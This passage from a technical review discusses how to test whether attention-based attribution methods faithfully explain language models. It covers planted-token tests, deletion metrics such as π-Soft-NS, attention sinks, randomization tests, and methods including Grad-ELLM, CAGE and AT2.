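The usual objection to these tests is that a real classifier combines evidence from many words, and a method that finds one decisive token may fail when no such token exists. Eshuijs and colleagues call the shortcuts in earlier studies extreme cases. Bastings and colleagues' own results support the objection. On IMDB, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 in the BiLSTM for a single token, but 0.35 when the token counted only if another was present. The tests in the thesis used only single planted words, so its good results may not extend even to pairs.

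In reply, Lee and colleagues argue that only an artificial setting can guarantee what a model relies on. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model, in which researchers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the method finds it. Simple shortcuts also occur in practice. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

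Failing this test is a good reason to reject a method, because a method that misses the only useful word in a text can't be trusted to find an unknown shortcut in a longer one. Passing is weaker evidence that a method can be trusted. A very easy task may also be unusually hard to explain with attention. A network can copy one decisive word to every position in its lower layers, and then it matters little where the upper layers attend. Upper-layer attention might be more informative on a task that combines evidence from the whole text.

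Raising r in Zhou and colleagues' procedure makes the task gradually less artificial. With r = 0.8, a classifier can get up to 80% of examples right from the original features and must use the planted one for the rest. For a classifier that reaches 100%, the planted feature adds 50 points of accuracy over guessing if it is added first, and at least 20 points if it is added after the original features. Its Shapley value is the average of these two gains, so it is at least 35 of the 50 points gained, or 70%. Zhou and colleagues tried this on bird photographs, where many attribution methods, including one based on Shapley values, often failed to follow the expected range. Their experiments on attention used only r = 0.5.

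## What can be tested in today's large language models?

Most models tested so far had at most a few hundred million parameters and chose one label per input. A current chat model has billions of parameters and may write hundreds of words. Deletion tests can work on such models with some changes, but randomization tests are harder to adapt, and hardly anyone has tried.

### Explaining an answer with many tokens

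An attribution explains one number, such as a classifier's score for "positive". A language model computes a new set of scores for every token it writes, so a tester has to choose which number to explain. A common choice is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Averaging attention over a whole answer can hide the part that matters. Suppose a user asks for the length of a player's shortest field goal, and the model answers "The shortest field goal was 21 yards." Most of these words follow from the question, and only "21" depends on the match report in the prompt. A heat map that averages attention over the seven words gives "21" only a seventh of the weight. Explaining each sentence or token separately avoids this problem but produces many heat maps.

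The result of a deletion test can also depend on whether the tester keeps the earlier part of the model's answer. If the model has already written that the field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards long, deleting those numbers from the prompt may hardly change the next sentence, because the answer still contains them.

### Attention matrices that the software never stores

According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each. It therefore computes 512 tables of attention weights, each of which grows with the square of the text's length. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the tables contain 51 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, they would take up 102 gigabytes, or 51 gigabytes without the half that the causal mask sets to zero. The model itself takes up about 2.5 gigabytes.

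Fast attention code such as FlashAttention avoids the problem by computing the attention tables in small blocks and discarding each block after use, so a tester has to recompute the weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, recompute only the attention from the answer to the prompt. For a 100-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt, they compute 100 rows per head instead of 10,000. On Llama 3.1 8B, their whole method, including this recomputation, took less than half as long as one run of the model.

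Rollout can't use the same shortcut because it needs the rows of every position that passes information on, but it can process one layer at a time. Attention flow is impractical at this length. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that it takes d²·n⁴ steps for d layers and n tokens, which is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ steps for 16 layers and 10,000 tokens.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in GPT-style models put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The usual explanation, which resembles Clark and colleagues' guess about [SEP] in BERT, is that a head with nothing useful to pass on still has to attend somewhere, and the first token is available to every position. If that token's value vector is short, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for [SEP], the large weight has little effect on the output.

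An attention sink can take almost all of the rollout score. Suppose every head gives the first token 80% of its attention. Rollout usually gives the residual connection half the weight, so each layer moves 40% of the other tokens' remaining score to the first token. The score stays there because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. After 12 layers, the other tokens together have 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, of the total.

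Sinks can also make a randomization test too easy to pass. They develop during training, so randomizing the model's parameters removes them. Suppose a trained model gives the first of ten tokens an attention weight of 0.80 and divides the rest equally, while a randomized model gives all ten 0.10. The cosine similarity between the two heat maps is only 0.39, which would normally count as a large change, even though neither model's attention distinguishes between the other nine tokens.

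The simplest fix is to drop the first token before comparing heat maps, as with BERT's special tokens. In a chat model, this usually removes none of the text, because the first token is a marker. Gradient-times-attention needs this correction less, because its scores also depend on the value vectors.

### Shuffled labels and random weights

Sarpong and Commey say that an attribution method must pass both randomization tests before anyone calls it an explanation, but that passing them is not sufficient. The label randomization test is impossible in its original form for a large language model. Each position's "label" is the next token, so a tester would have to shuffle the next tokens and train a second model until it memorized them.

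Even a huge budget would not let a large language model memorize its training data with the tokens shuffled. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens, and comparable open models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. If recording each shuffled token took only 10 bits, the full set would take 1.2 × 10¹³ bits, over 90 times what 8 billion 16-bit weights can hold. A tester could instead fine-tune the model on a small classification task with shuffled labels, but the result would be as hard to interpret as it is for BERT.

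Parameter randomization needs no training, but a language model with random weights writes nonsense. If the tester explains whatever the trained and randomized models each write, the two attributions are for different answers. This problem affects even raw attention, which doesn't depend on the output scores, because the heat map comes from the attention rows of the answer's tokens. It is better to feed the trained model's answer to both models and explain the log-probability of that answer, so that only the weights differ. For a task with two labels, the tester can explain the difference between the scores of the two label words.

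No one appears to have published a parameter randomization test of attention-based scores on a language model with more than a billion parameters. One of the closest tests, in *Playing the network backward*, included GAE and used ViT-B/16, an image transformer with about 86 million parameters. After full randomization, GAE's heat maps were among the least similar to the originals, along with those of plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Another, by Heap and colleagues, randomized language models from the Pythia family but tested features from sparse autoencoders, not attention.

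Computing time doesn't explain the gap. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Xin Huang and Antoni Chan, reports that an attention heat map for Llama 3.1 8B took 0.31 seconds on a single graphics card in tests on film reviews. At that speed, running 200 texts through each of 20 random networks would take about 21 minutes, not counting the time to create the networks. A full cascade through the model's 32 layers would take roughly 11 hours.

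### Models without public weights

The developers of a closed model could run these tests, but outsiders can't run most of them. Attention methods require the attention weights, gradient methods also require the gradients, and randomization tests require access to the parameters.

Even a method that ignores the model's internals may need data that a chat service doesn't provide. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) calculates a token's importance from next-token probabilities alone. It compares the probability of the answer given the full prompt with the answer's average probability when other tokens replace that token, weighted by how likely each replacement is in that context. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, so 0.60 and 0.15 give log 4 = 1.39. The probabilities are easy to get when a model runs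 locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Without them, an outsider can only change the prompt and see how the answers change.

### Comparing methods that keep the same amount of text

Researchers have run several deletion tests on open models. Some use the metrics Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan applied to language models in 2024. These metrics use each attribution score, scaled between 0 and 1, as a probability instead of removing a fixed number of top tokens. A token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying in the text under Soft-NS, which measures sufficiency, and a 90% chance of being removed under Soft-NC, which measures comprehensiveness. Removal means setting the token's embedding to zero.

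The metrics then measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Let D₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero, D_keep the distance when high-scored tokens tend to stay, and D_remove the distance when they tend to go. Then

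Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep)/D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove/D₀

Higher is better for both. If D₀ is 0.8, D_keep is 0.2 and D_remove is 0.4, Soft-NS is 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.5.

Huang and Chan point out that a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while raw attention kept 17. Random scores therefore reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention. On this measure, random scores did better than every established method in the comparison.

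Their corrected versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, first raise each score s to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.64 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.45. The first keeps 0.68 tokens on average and the second 1.34. For a target of 0.5, α is ½ for the first method and 2 for the second, and both end up with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The original metrics would have rated the two methods differently, although the methods differ only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. For classification they test the label word, and for longer answers they test every fifth token and average the results.

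They also introduce Grad-ELLM, an attribution method closely related to gradient-times-attention. For each token the model writes, it scores the input tokens in several layers and adds the results. In one layer, the score of token i is

max(0, λᵢ (w · vᵢ))

where vᵢ is the token's value vector, w is the gradient of the next token's score with respect to the attention output, and λᵢ replaces the attention weight. To get λᵢ, Grad-ELLM rescales the dot products of queries and keys so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With dot products of 0, 2 and 1 for "a fantastic movie", softmax gives 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, while the rescaling gives 0, 1 and 0.5. This spreads the scores over more tokens. Like GAE, Grad-ELLM discards negative contributions and credits everything at a position in a higher layer to the token that started there.

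These are the average areas over five datasets: IMDB, SST-2, BoolQ, a set of questions about stories, and a set of biographies.

| Method | π-Soft-NC, Llama 8B | π-Soft-NC, Mistral 7B | π-Soft-NC, Llama 70B | π-Soft-NS, Llama 8B | π-Soft-NS, Mistral 7B | π-Soft-NS, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 |
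| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 |

Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness in all three models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Its large lead in Llama 8B comes from BoolQ, where it scored 2.40 and raw attention scored 1.57. Without BoolQ, raw attention is slightly ahead, 0.57 to 0.55. Both BoolQ scores are above 1, which means that removing some of the tokens changed the output more than removing all of them, so the all-zero text was a poor reference point there. Huang and Chan also relied on these same metrics to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset.

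Raw attention does surprisingly well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it has the best sufficiency in the comparison and almost matches Grad-ELLM's comprehensiveness. In a standard deletion test, which measures how often removing the top tokens changes the predicted label, it also has the best average for Mistral (0.302, against 0.271 for Grad-ELLM and 0.238 for random scores). The comparison has no baseline that removes tokens in a fixed order, so some of attention's lead over random scores may come from position alone.

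The ranking also depends on whether the model can redirect its attention after the removal. Huang and Chan repeated the test with the attention weights fixed at their original values, so that the change in output mainly reflects the lost content. Several methods then consistently outperformed raw attention. They conclude that some tokens that receive attention have little effect on the output.

The altered texts are still unrealistic after the correction for length, because each random draw sets some embeddings to zero. This was one of the most disruptive replacements Hase and colleagues tried on BERT. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task or because the methods rank the top tokens badly.

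*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) scores attention rollout on models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, but it uses the uncorrected metrics, so the scores partly reflect how much of the text rollout keeps. Some scores are negative, which the formulas above don't allow, so the paper must calculate them differently.

### Following influence through the answer

When a model reasons step by step, a sentence in the prompt may affect the final answer only through an intermediate step. Most methods explain each output token separately and add up its direct links to the prompt, which leaves this influence out. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a remedy called CAGE:

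1. Use any attribution method to score how much each output token or sentence depends on everything before it, including earlier output.
2. Replace negative scores with zero and rescale each set of scores to add up to 1.
3. Put the results in a matrix A and add up the influence along all paths, which gives A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes an intermediate step before its final answer. The intermediate step depends 90% on sentence 1 and 10% on sentence 2. The final answer depends 10% on sentence 1, 30% on sentence 2 and 60% on the intermediate step. Sentence 2 ranks first if we count only the direct links from the sentences to the final answer. CAGE also counts influence through the intermediate step, so it gives sentence 1 a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and sentence 2 a score of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. The calculation resembles rollout,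 with steps of the answer in place of layers.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets. In Facts, the model must repeat three of nine statements from Wikipedia. Math contains word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. MorehopQA has questions that require combining several facts from a long text.

They used two deletion metrics. RISE, named after the paper that introduced deletion curves for images, is the area under such a curve, with end-of-text markers replacing the prompt's sentences one by one. MAS also takes into account whether the sizes of the scores match their effects. Lower is better for both. CAGE beat the sum of direct links in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math. (The paper's headline figure of 40% comes from a different measure, which checks whether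 the scores cover all the relevant sentences of a Math problem evenly.)

The gains were much smaller for the only attention-based method in the study, which multiplies attention by Integrated Gradients. The table compares its RISE results with those of a method that replaces one sentence at a time.

| Dataset and model | Attention × IG, direct links | Attention × IG, CAGE | Sentence replacement, direct links | Sentence replacement, CAGE |
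|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| MorehopQA, Qwen 3 8B | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Facts, Llama 3 8B | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.245 | 0.227 |
| Facts, Qwen 3 8B | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Math, Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Math, Qwen 3 8B | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

In these six rows, CAGE improved the attention-based method by about 4% on average and sentence replacement by about 18%. In a smaller test on MorehopQA with Qwen 3 14B, the attention-based score barely changed, from 0.335 to 0.332. Sentence replacement has an advantage because it inserts the same markers as the test. Integrated Gradients has no such advantage over its own product with attention, but multiplying by attention still didn't clearly help. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, it improved the RISE result for direct links in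 five, worsened it in six and left one unchanged.

The consistent gains are good evidence that indirect influence matters in long answers, but weaker evidence that CAGE traces the right paths. In one Facts example, CAGE gives some credit to a statement that the model had repeated earlier but not in the part being explained. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already used. But CAGE would assign such credit whenever the base method links a sentence to earlier output, whatever the reason for the link.

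### Learning which heads to use

Averaging attention over all heads treats them as equally informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how much to rely on each one. Their method, AT2, calculates the score of a piece of the prompt as

Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to that piece in head h)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. The coefficients θₕ are the only thing to learn, and they stay the same for every text.

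To collect training data, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed a random selection of each prompt's tokens, half on average, by preventing the model from attending to them. They recorded the new probability of the original answer and repeated this 32 times per example, for a total of 64,000 runs of the model. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the recorded probabilities. Explaining a new answer requires no further deletions.

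AT2 was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with 400 examples from each of six datasets. One measure was how far the log-probability of a sentence in the answer fell after the five highest-scored pieces of the prompt were removed. The other was the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities after random deletions. For the reasoning model, the pieces also included the "thoughts" it wrote before answering.

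AT2 consistently did better than average attention and plain gradients. It performed about as well as a method that fits a separate formula to each example using many deletions, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite badly. It also worked nearly as well when its training examples came from a general dataset instead of the task itself. On questions with several irrelevant passages, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers.

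This is the best evidence so far that attention weights in large language models contain information about which tokens matter. It doesn't show that the usual heat map is faithful, because the same weights were unreliable until deletions were used to choose the heads. AT2 also shares LIME's built-in advantage in deletion tests, although the advantage is smaller because its coefficients have to work on new texts.

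### Agreement and validity

Any test that removes tokens depends on how the model handles their absence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, makes this part of the definition of faithfulness. It comes from the company Guide Labs, and its authors include Julius Adebayo, who led the original randomization tests. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token, and a stated tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

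- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, with an error of at most ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

Suppose an attribution implies that masking "fantastic" will lower the score for "positive" by 2.0, and the actual drop is 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.5, the attribution meets the agreement condition for this intervention. If the model's training included no masks, the attribution still fails on validity, because the drop of 1.8 may be a reaction to the mask.

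Raw attention can't meet the first condition, because a weight of 0.67 doesn't predict any particular change in the output without a rule that converts weights into effects. AT2 learns such a rule, but it optimises a correlation rather than the size of the error. The second condition is a problem for all the tests on large models described here, because ordinary language models don't learn to handle zero embeddings, misplaced end-of-text markers or prompts with half their tokens hidden.

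Madsen and colleagues built their own model, Steerling-8B, to meet the definition. They included masked text in its training, much as Hase and colleagues did with BERT, but from the start of pretraining. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs, which makes Steerling-8B, has an interest in a definition that its product satisfies and most existing models don't. The two conditions are still reasonable, and they match the main objections to earlier deletion tests.

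Masking is a valid test for a model trained with masks, but whether an attribution agrees with the test still depends on which tokens the tester masks. Steerling-8B scores each input token by masking it and measuring the change in output, so each score is correct by construction for that one mask. The scores may still be unfaithful for pairs of tokens. If a sentence contains both "fantastic" and "wonderful", each word could score zero even if masking both would reverse the prediction.
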